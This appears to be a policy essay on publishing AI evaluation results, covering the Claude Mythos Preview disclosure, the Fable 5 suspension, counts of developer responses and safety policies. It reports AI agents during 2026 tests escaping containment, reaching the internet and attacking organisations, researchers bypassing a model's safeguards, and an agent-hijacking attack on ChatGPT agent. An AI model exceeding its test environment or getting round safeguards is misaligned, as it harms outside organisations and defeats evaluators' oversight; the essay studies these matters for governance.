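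Christiano accepted that publication would speed up progress somewhat, but he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from this speedup. People who build models already have a good sense of what those models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Many developers were already moving about as fast as their chips and trained staff allowed. Christiano also thought that extra investment now would use up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later, when time to prepare would be more valuable.

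He also argued, more controversially, that faster progress on agents might itself be good for safety. At the time, developers built agents by having a language model solve a problem in steps that a person could read, and he thought this was safer than training one large system whose methods nobody could follow. A critic replied that developers would soon train agents directly on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to inspect. Reinforcement learning has since become an important part of agent training, so this prediction has held up fairly well. The critic still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and another commenter pointed out that this conclusion did not depend on the argument about agents.

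Other objections apply to sharing in general. One critic of the evaluation effort doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding to the news that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Without such a plan, better information would not reduce the risk much. Another commenter thought that whether such work helps depends on whether other people would soon have tried the same thing anyway. Testing an agent that hobbyists are about to build gives useful warning, but building a better one than they would have managed may create the danger the test is meant to reveal. This second objection applies more strongly to sharing methods than to sharing scores.

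Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied the racing objection with a mathematical model in which competitors can cut corners on safety to improve their chances of winning, which raises the risk of a disaster. Public information about their capabilities has two opposite effects. It can reassure a competitor that wrongly believes it is behind, but it can also show two competitors that they are almost level, which tempts each to take risks for a small advantage. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) emphasised the second effect. It assumed that the more capable competitor always wins and that only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

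Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped both assumptions. They introduced a measure of how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably greater capability leads to victory. When the race is not very decisive, luck matters so much that nobody gains enough from skimping on safety, and the race is safe whether or not capabilities are public. The risk rises as the race becomes more decisive, and at first it is highest when each competitor knows only its own capability. Public information becomes the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. The model also suggests that disasters become more likely when a losing competitor's carelessness can cause one, because each competitor then bears less of the harm from its own shortcuts.

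The racing objection is therefore strongest when a small lead could settle the outcome for good. Developers now release new models every few weeks and a small lead rarely lasts long, which suggests that the race has not been very decisive so far. But if a company expects automated AI research to turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, news that a rival's model can do the work of AI researchers could be a strong reason to take risks. News that the model can help a novice grow cells is a much weaker reason, because that ability has little bearing on who will win. The objection therefore gives more reason for caution about publishing results on automated research than results on biology. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any single theoretical model, including their own.

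### When a private briefing does better

If a model finds a flaw in one company's software, that company can fix it without knowing what anyone else believes. Anthropic's partners could do this when they had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. A private warning works well when a few organisations can fix the problem, want to, and don't have to wait for others to act.

Private warnings become less reliable when many organisations have to act together. In the example with two developers, a briefing had to reach each of them with a probability of at least 0.75. If there are n developers and holding back pays 4 only when all of them do it, the condition becomes

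4qⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 3.

With five developers, each briefing must have at least a 0.93 probability of reaching its developer. With the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the minimum is about 0.965. Doubt about whether even one developer has heard is enough to make the others release.

Officials can avoid this difficulty without telling the public if they brief all the developers together. The result is then common knowledge among the people in the room, who may be the only ones whose choices matter. Chwe's work on networks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, shows that a small group whose members all talk to each other can act together when a larger group without those links can't. Suppose each of four companies will pause only if at least three do, and each knows this only about itself and the companies it talks to. If they are linked in a square, each talks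 to two others and so knows that three companies are willing, but none pauses because each is unsure whether its neighbours know this too. If the same number of links instead connects three companies to one another and the fourth to only one of them, those three will pause.

A closed meeting works only if each person in it would hold back once they were confident that the others would too. If the payoff for releasing alone is 5, they can all have common knowledge of the danger and still release. Customers and legislators, who might have lowered that payoff, would not know there was anything to object to.

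## How one disclosure created pressure: Claude Mythos Preview

American officials heard about Claude Mythos Preview privately before Anthropic announced it, while regulators elsewhere seem mostly to have learned of it from the news. The case allows a rough comparison between a private briefing and a public warning, though a leak in March complicates that comparison.

### From a leak to an executive order

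On March 26, 2026, Fortune (2026) revealed that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model where anyone could find it online. In the draft, Anthropic said it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026.

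On April 7, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally. Instead, it would give access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own systems. Many of the partners had already had access for several weeks.

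Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In one test, the model had to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. It succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Overview*, an outside summary of the card. According to the same summary, Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the company to withhold the model.

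That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported the meeting later that week. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on April 10. By April 12, British financial regulators were in urgent talks with the government's cybersecurity agency and major banks, Reuters (2026) reported.

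UK AISI published its own test results about a week after the announcement. By then, finance ministers and central bankers were gathering in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, but The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that Mythos dominated the discussions. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, the international body of regulators that he chairs. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that the company agreed.

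On April 22, a group of British financial leaders and officials convened by the Bank said the industry was "prepared" (Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)). On May 15, however, the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury told firms to take active steps against faster and more disruptive AI-driven attacks.

The White House began to consider vetting new models before their release. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval. President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Trump told reporters he didn't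 want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The draft would have set up a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release, and it expressly ruled out a licensing scheme. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the order Trump signed on June 2 kept the review voluntary and changed little except to cut the 90 days to 30.

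### The suspension in June

The "recall" in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* involved two versions of a newer model, not Mythos Preview. Anthropic released both versions on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

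Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Just Security cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

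Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies access Mythos 5 in late June. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the controls ended.

The original warning kept models of this class off the general market for nine weeks, from April 7 to June 9, or 12 weeks counting the suspension. Anthropic then sold the same underlying abilities to everyone with filters and reserved versions with fewer filters for approved users. In October it began accepting applications from qualifying security professionals for three tiers of access that include Claude Mythos 5.1.

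### What each audience received

The public got the warning, the scores and a few worked examples. From these, a small bank could learn that attackers might soon find flaws faster, but not which of its own systems were weak. UK AISI gave organisations similarly general advice, which was to install security updates, control who can use each system, and keep good logs.

Partners could use the model to check their own code. This also helped people who never used the model, because a fix to a common browser or operating system reaches everyone who installs the update. It helped less with software that only one bank or hospital uses. Despite the restrictions, unauthorised users gained access through an outside vendor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

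American officials got briefings, and some got the model, but not always those who most obviously needed it. On April 21, Axios reported that CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants from cyberattack, had no access, although other agencies did. Citing security, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120 (Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). By June 2, Anthropic had added another 150 organisations.

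Vice President JD Vance worried about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, few of which could have expected to be on such a list. In Britain, the industry group that discussed Mythos in April included the chief executives of the eight largest banks, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. In June, the group published guidance that smaller firms could also read. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) reports that the European Union was still talking to Anthropic in May about getting its banks tested for weaknesses. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on July 9, Bailey (2026) called restricted access an important part of managing the risk, but he also said the risks would cross borders and wanted more international cooperation.

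### The publicity objection

Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's messaging "fear-based marketing". The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the alarm as "BS from self-delusion" and argued that smaller, cheaper models could probably get similar results. NewsX quotes both him and Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic of the industry's claims, who thought the reaction was overhyped.

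Anthropic stood to gain, because a model too dangerous to sell is a good advertisement for a company's other models. Bove reports that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares after a funding round in May valued it at $965 billion. But it also gave up general sales of its best model for weeks. A commercial motive would not make the warning false, so the more important part of the objection concerns what the model could do.

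Outsiders could check some of this. Anthropic published details of flaws that developers had already repaired. For others, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. Once the flaws are fixed and Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can recompute the codes and confirm that the company had those findings in April. The totals are harder to verify. Bailey's letter cites Anthropic's figure of 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by May 22, but that figure does not show how many were real or serious.

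UK AISI, which had no model to sell, found that Mythos Preview outperformed earlier models, so it was hard to argue that Anthropic had made up the improvement. But the test had no defenders, so it did not show whether the model could break into well-defended systems. It also did not settle LeCun's argument about cheaper models. That would require giving several of them the software that Anthropic had searched, without revealing where the flaws were, and comparing what each found and at what cost. No capability test alone could show that Anthropic was right to withhold the model, because that also depends on how fast defenders can fix flaws.

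Later evidence supports Anthropic's warning but not the impression that Mythos was unique. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed similar abilities within weeks, and OpenAI also restricted its cyber version to selected users, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark. The Associated Press reported in June that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems during a test, according to Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026). That month, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing out that weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. This resembles LeCun's argument, although those flaws were minor. Anthropic's warning seems to have been largely accurate and good for its business.

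### Whether the disclosure caused the response

The order in which officials learned of the danger and acted on it gives some evidence about causes.

| Response | Date | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vance and Bessent question the heads of technology companies | About a week before the announcement, by one account | Private warnings, perhaps the leak |
| Bessent and Powell warn bank chiefs | April 7 | Mainly private warnings |
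| Canadian and British regulators meet banks | From April 10 | The announcement, and news of the Treasury meeting |
| Trump signs the order | June 2 | Briefings, publicity, rival models and earlier plans |
| The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 | Amazon's report, shared privately |

The earliest American responses probably did not depend on the announcement. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the two men had asked technology executives about the security of AI models a week earlier. The Treasury meeting took place on the day of the announcement, so officials probably planned it using what Anthropic had already told them.

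Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) also report, in the Wall Street Journal article *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, that a private White House briefing played an important role in the administration's response. Their sources said the briefing helped to alarm Vance, whose call with AI executives then started that response. They date the call to April and name some different participants, so this may have been a second call. Even the earlier call came after the leak, so there is no clear example of US officials acting while the public knew nothing.

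The timing in Britain fits public disclosure better. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports that on April 14 Bailey said he might have thought events in the Gulf were the latest challenge until "you wake up to find" what Anthropic's model could do. He thought this had been the previous Friday, which was three days after the announcement and the day Bloomberg was reporting on the Treasury meeting. The remark was casual, but in July Bailey also wrote that the Bank had focused on the issue since the model's release. UK AISI, which is part of the same government, may have had the model earlier, since it published its results so soon. If so, what it knew apparently did not reach the governor in time to prevent his surprise.

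Anthropic's refusal to sell the model probably mattered as much as the model's test scores. Developers had published worrying results before, but those had not displaced a war from the agenda of an international finance meeting. Few ministers could judge what success on 84% of a set of Firefox tasks meant, but they could understand a company withholding its best product. Each could also see that the others had noticed, which made it easier to raise the subject together. The effect of the disclosure therefore can't be separated cleanly from the effect of withholding the model. Another developer that published similar scores with an ordinary release might get much less attention.

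The June order had other causes too. According to *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), a source told Axios that a framework for testing AI used by government was already being developed before Mythos appeared. An official told The Daily Beast that the order shelved in May had taken months to develop. Bessent wanted faster action to protect the financial system, and GPT-5.5 showed that the problem went beyond one company. Trump also faced pressure from inside his coalition. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures asked for mandatory testing. Technology executives and investors pushed the other way. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played key roles.

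CSIS traces the order to Mythos but concludes that the episode did little to change the administration's overall approach. The voluntary review also added little to CAISI's existing testing agreements with developers. The disclosure explains the speed and breadth of official attention better than it explains the order's contents, which resulted more from the struggle inside the administration.

If Anthropic had told only officials, Bessent and Powell would probably still have warned the largest American banks, because they did so in a closed meeting. Regulators in London and Ottawa would have had to wait for the US government, Anthropic or UK AISI to tell them. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, would have had less reason to write to Bailey in June about the risk, and British banks outside the main industry group might have heard nothing. A closed briefing for the whole Financial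 Stability Board could have alerted the main regulators at once, but someone would first have had to decide to tell them all.

Complete secrecy would have been difficult anyway. Dozens of organisations had the model or were about to get it, and California's SB 53 probably required Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it gave them access. To keep the matter among officials, Anthropic would also have had to withhold the model from the companies that were to fix the flaws.

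The publicity also alerted attackers that AI could now find flaws in every major operating system. The publicity probably did not lead to GPT-5.5, which arrived too soon afterwards for OpenAI to have developed it in response.

The government's most forceful step, the June suspension, followed a private report of Amazon's findings. Officials did not need public pressure to act within days. But their decision was not well tested, because neither the findings nor the government's reasoning was public, and outside researchers could not point out before the suspension that older models could do the same thing.

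### A public warning followed by a classified process

In April, anyone could read which model had caused the alarm, how it had scored and what the British government's testers had concluded. The June order left the next such judgement to the NSA, which would use its classified benchmark.

British financial authorities have continued to explain their thinking in public. In his letter, Bailey withheld information about individual firms' defences but gave the Bank's overall assessment, so a member of Parliament can question that assessment without learning which banks are weak.

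Anthropic, whose public warning had created much of this pressure, also agreed to share more with the government in private. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026), it promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and to send officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them. It also asked for "a durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases, but five weeks later the White House declined to publish its own framework.

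## How often findings lead to safety measures

Few evaluation results get the attention that Mythos Preview did. More often, an evaluator publishes a report, some specialists read it, and the developer either changes something or doesn't. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published a count of how often developers visibly respond, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

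### A count of 1,120 findings

Casper and colleagues collected 1,120 distinct findings from 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then kept only adverse findings that were based on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety policies. That left 211 findings, of which 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

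For these 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found such a response to 25 of the findings and none to the other 154 (86%). They also found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

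This count would exclude the invented company's biology trial, because the company ran the trial itself. If an outside evaluator published a report on a way to get around the company's biology filter, whether the company got credit for a response would depend on both its actions and its statements.

| What the company does | What it says in public | Does it count as a response? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the filter | Describes the repair and credits the report | Yes |
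| Repairs the filter | That it has strengthened its safeguards | No, because it doesn't mention the finding |
| Repairs the filter | Nothing | No |
| Adds a line to its terms of use | Credits the report | Probably not, because the measure is too weak for the risk |
| Nothing yet | Thanks the evaluator and promises to study the report | No, because it has taken no specific measure |

Customers are equally safe in the first three rows, so the 86% includes silence as well as inaction. If companies quietly fixed a share s of the 154 problems, their true rate of response was

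(25 + 154s) / 179.

That reaches one half only if s is at least 0.42, which would mean about 65 fixes that no company has publicly linked to the finding. This is possible, since developers change their models and filters constantly and have little reason to publicize each weakness. The attribution rule still makes sense, because without it the researchers would have had to credit companies with every improvement that happened to follow a report.

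Other features of the count could make companies look less responsive than they are. Companies had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study appeared. A capability finding may need no new measure if the company already has an adequate safeguard. For the 25 successes, a company's statement that it acted on a finding is fairly good evidence of why it acted, but not of whether the repair worked.

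The researchers could not count findings that evaluators never published, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the one they measured. A company may quickly fix a flaw that an evaluator reports in confidence, but it may also use confidentiality to hide a finding that would be expensive to act on. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently and in ways that others can attribute and verify. The same lack of evidence makes it hard for a legislator to find out whether a particular flaw still exists.

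The study also compares evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Casper and colleagues think AI companies would respond more consistently if evaluation had formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, as those industries do. For the filter, the evaluator would have a right to test it, and the company would have to answer the report and fix the flaw. Someone else would then check the fix, both at the time and later.

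An overseer can do some of this without the power to order repairs. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can only make recommendations. But when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires the secretary to reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI would have revealed which of the 154 findings companies had fixed, rejected or ignored, though it would not have forced them to act.

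Follow-up matters more in AI than in most industries because the products change so often. Brundage and colleagues note that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them. An evaluator who confirmed that a filter worked in March may therefore know little about the version customers use in June.

### Repairs made in private

In some of the clearest cases, a confidential report led to a fix. In 2025, CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI's engineers at first considered the flaws "useless" to an attacker because of other protections. By combining the flaws with a known technique for hijacking AI agents, researchers could then take over another user's agent about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately,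 and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

The engineers had seen the flaws but misjudged them, so the repair depended on outsiders who kept working on the problem. Publicity at that stage would only have created a risk that somebody would copy the attack. OpenAI described the episode after repairing the flaws, so the private reporting also led to a public record.

UK AISI did similar work on protections against biological misuse. Between May and August 2025 it helped OpenAI test and improve the safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave it prototypes of safeguards that the company had not made public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave both institutes access to its systems at various stages of development. One of their attacks led Anthropic to restructure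 its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

Several organisations report these repairs, but their accounts aren't independent. NIST credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", but both NIST and UK AISI refer readers to the two companies' posts for the details. The companies chose which repairs to describe, and nobody has published a full list of what the institutes reported. The cases therefore show that private findings can lead to quick repairs, but outsiders can't calculate how often they do.

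In all of these cases, the flaw was in one company's product, the company could fix it without asking anyone else, and the fix let it keep selling the product. A finding that a company should delay a profitable model would be a much harder test of the private route, but there is no comparable public record of how companies have responded to such findings.

A developer can also prevent findings from shaping safeguards before release by withholding the model from evaluators. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Anthropic had earlier let government researchers work with unfinished safeguards. UK AISI could still find flaws after the release, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before people were using the model.

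### When a threshold leads to action

A company that sets a threshold says in advance how it will respond to a result, which ought to make a response more likely. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of High biological capability. That July it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. OpenAI said in the system card that this was a precaution, and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The decision triggered the safeguards that OpenAI's policy requires at that level. OpenAI also began measuring refusals with longer and more realistic conversations, which it expected to be harder for its models.

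Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, when it first released a model with filters to block help with biological weapons. Both companies added safeguards before release because of uncertain results, without waiting for proof of danger, which is roughly how their policies were designed to work.

Even when a threshold triggers a safety measure, the measure may not cover everyone. Anthropic's filters, for example, missed its contractors' conversations for almost a year. Outsiders may also disagree with a company about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR did with Anthropic over automated research.

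Filters cost a company some money and annoy some customers, but a pause in training costs far more, and Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to stop training stronger models if it could not put the required protections in place. Version 3.0, announced in February 2026, no longer commits the company to do so regardless of what other companies do. It separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and several of the most demanding measures are now only recommendations.

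Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. It said that evaluations had been less decisive than it had hoped, and that it often could neither show that a model had crossed a threshold nor rule it out. It also said that governments had done less than it expected, and that some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Finally, it argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

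This last argument is the problem of the two developers again, since a company that holds back alone loses customers and prevents nothing. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise, and a commitment that lapses when rivals keep going will lapse just when keeping it would lose customers. In July, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the changes. It also said that companies' policies generally had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The same month, NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

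Anthropic's revised policy commits the company to regular risk reports, and METR's criticisms this autumn were of one of them. Outsiders can therefore learn about a dangerous result more easily, although Anthropic's weaker promise makes its response harder to predict. The company withheld Mythos Preview in April even though its policy did not require this, so a weaker promise has not always made it less cautious.

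Companies still use these policies to defend themselves. In September a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company replied by pointing to its dangerous-capability tests and its scaling policy. A reader could reasonably take the tests as evidence of care, but Anthropic's policy and others like it deserve less weight, since the median policy scored just 18% in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues.

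### Incidents during testing

In the summer of 2026, several evaluations led to real incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On July 28, UK AISI discovered unauthorised actions in its own tests. The next day, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about another incident involving OpenAI's models.

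UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but some of the agents had been active before anyone noticed. The institute said it had no monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they ran (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). It also said that its instructions did not explicitly rule out some of what the agents did, that the nearly impossible tasks may have pushed them towards unusual approaches, and that they were more persistent than staff had expected.

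UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and said that before resuming them it would allow internet access only where a test needed it, monitor evaluations live, and redesign its tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, it reported that it had made all three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could now resume most of its evaluation work, though it described this as only the first phase.

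This is about the clearest link between a finding and a safety measure during the year. The institute published the finding, named the measures, explained that the finding had led to them, and reported back two months later. But the measures applied to the institute's own laboratory. During the two-month pause, the British government could not run its most demanding cyber tests, while developers went on releasing models.

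The Hugging Face incident contributed to OpenAI's two-week training pause. OpenAI has also changed its defenses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. AI systems now sort almost all security alerts before a person sees them, and models search the company's own network for weaknesses an attacker could use. People still make the most consequential decisions.

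The incident also changed the argument about outside evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, uses it to argue for embedded evaluators, as does Apollo Research. Two months later, OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors. The incident made the case for such access much easier to explain, though OpenAI had other reasons for the move, including its dispute with the three researchers it dismissed.

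Incidents have some advantages over test scores as a source of pressure for safety measures. When a model succeeds in three of ten simulated attacks, readers have to decide whether the simulation was realistic and whether three is a lot. Those questions don't arise when a model breaks into a real company. The company can also complain, ask for compensation or go to the police, whereas a bad test result harms nobody in particular. And an incident forces the responsible organisation to act quickly, if only to prevent a repeat.

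Incidents can also direct attention to the wrong problem. These incidents all happened in tests, some with safeguards reduced, and the obvious fix was better containment. Better containment doesn't stop a customer from deliberately using a model to attack someone. In biology, there may never be a comparable warning, because an incident could be the catastrophe that the evaluations are meant to prevent.

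### What governments did about the incidents

The European Commission has taken the most formal steps. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and had asked both companies for more information, including whether the models had affected any organisations based in the EU. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc reports that the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

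The AI Act allows such large fines that a finding against either company would have far greater consequences than almost anything Casper and colleagues counted. The Commission would first have to overcome the Act's exemption for research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had already contested this reading in October, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

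The EU's strongest powers do not cover the stage of development at which the year's most alarming results occurred, if the lawyers are right. If the Commission is right, companies will have a legal reason to contain their evaluations properly, but they may also have a reason to run fewer risky ones or to say less about those that go wrong. Both companies' public disclosures of their incidents are now the basis for a possible case against them.

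On September 22 the British prime minister committed the government to working towards standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several of the practices companies use to manage them have not kept up. It offers to help companies develop better practices, which could later become formal standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

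OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. It calls on governments to require frontier developers, companies that host models and organisations that use them to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has a commercial reason to ask for this, because a rule that also bound its rivals would spare it from bearing the cost of such measures alone. Still, the proposal is evidence that a developer can respond to a bad result by supporting regulation instead of resisting it.

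### Public opinion and the White House accord

By the autumn of 2026, Americans were worried about AI, and politicians almost certainly knew it. AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's November comparison, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, cites the Quinnipiac poll and found the same balance of opinion in all five surveys it examined.

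None of these figures measures the effect of evaluations. People may think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs, dislike what it has done to the internet or have heard a famous scientist's warning. To isolate the effect of a test result, a pollster would have to ask the same questions shortly before and after its publication, or show the result to a random half of the respondents. Evaluations probably had some influence on opinion through the news about Mythos and the summer's incidents. But the polls also came just after a researcher's widely reported resignation from Anthropic, which people could understand without a technical explanation.

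On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, making voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

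It was a considerable change for an administration that had refused in August to publish its own testing framework, and whose June order had relied on a classified benchmark. Evaluations plausibly contributed to the change. They revealed what Mythos Preview could do, and the summer's incidents happened while developers and evaluators were testing models. But the polls, the resignation and the approaching midterm elections may also have contributed, and companies that faced different rules in several states had their own reasons to want a federal arrangement. Nobody has published an account from inside the negotiations that shows how much each factor mattered.

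Evaluators' influence is easier to see in what the companies agreed to do. The White House asked for outside auditors, which evaluators had been recommending for years, rather than a donation to research or another set of principles. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that by mid-September officials, companies and policy specialists were already debating who could be trusted to do such work. Some evaluators had come under attack for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. If the president's supporters regard an auditor as partisan, its conclusions may be easy to dismiss, however careful its tests.

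Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House in 2023, using their public disclosures. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83.3%. As with the count by Casper and colleagues, a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would have scored badly.

The new accord has one commitment that will be simple to check, which is that each of the six companies will have an outside auditor by January. It will be harder to find out what the auditors may see, whom they report to and whether a company has to act on what they find. The auditors are due to be in place a month before the minimum standards, so they may have to begin work without knowing what the companies' controls are supposed to achieve.
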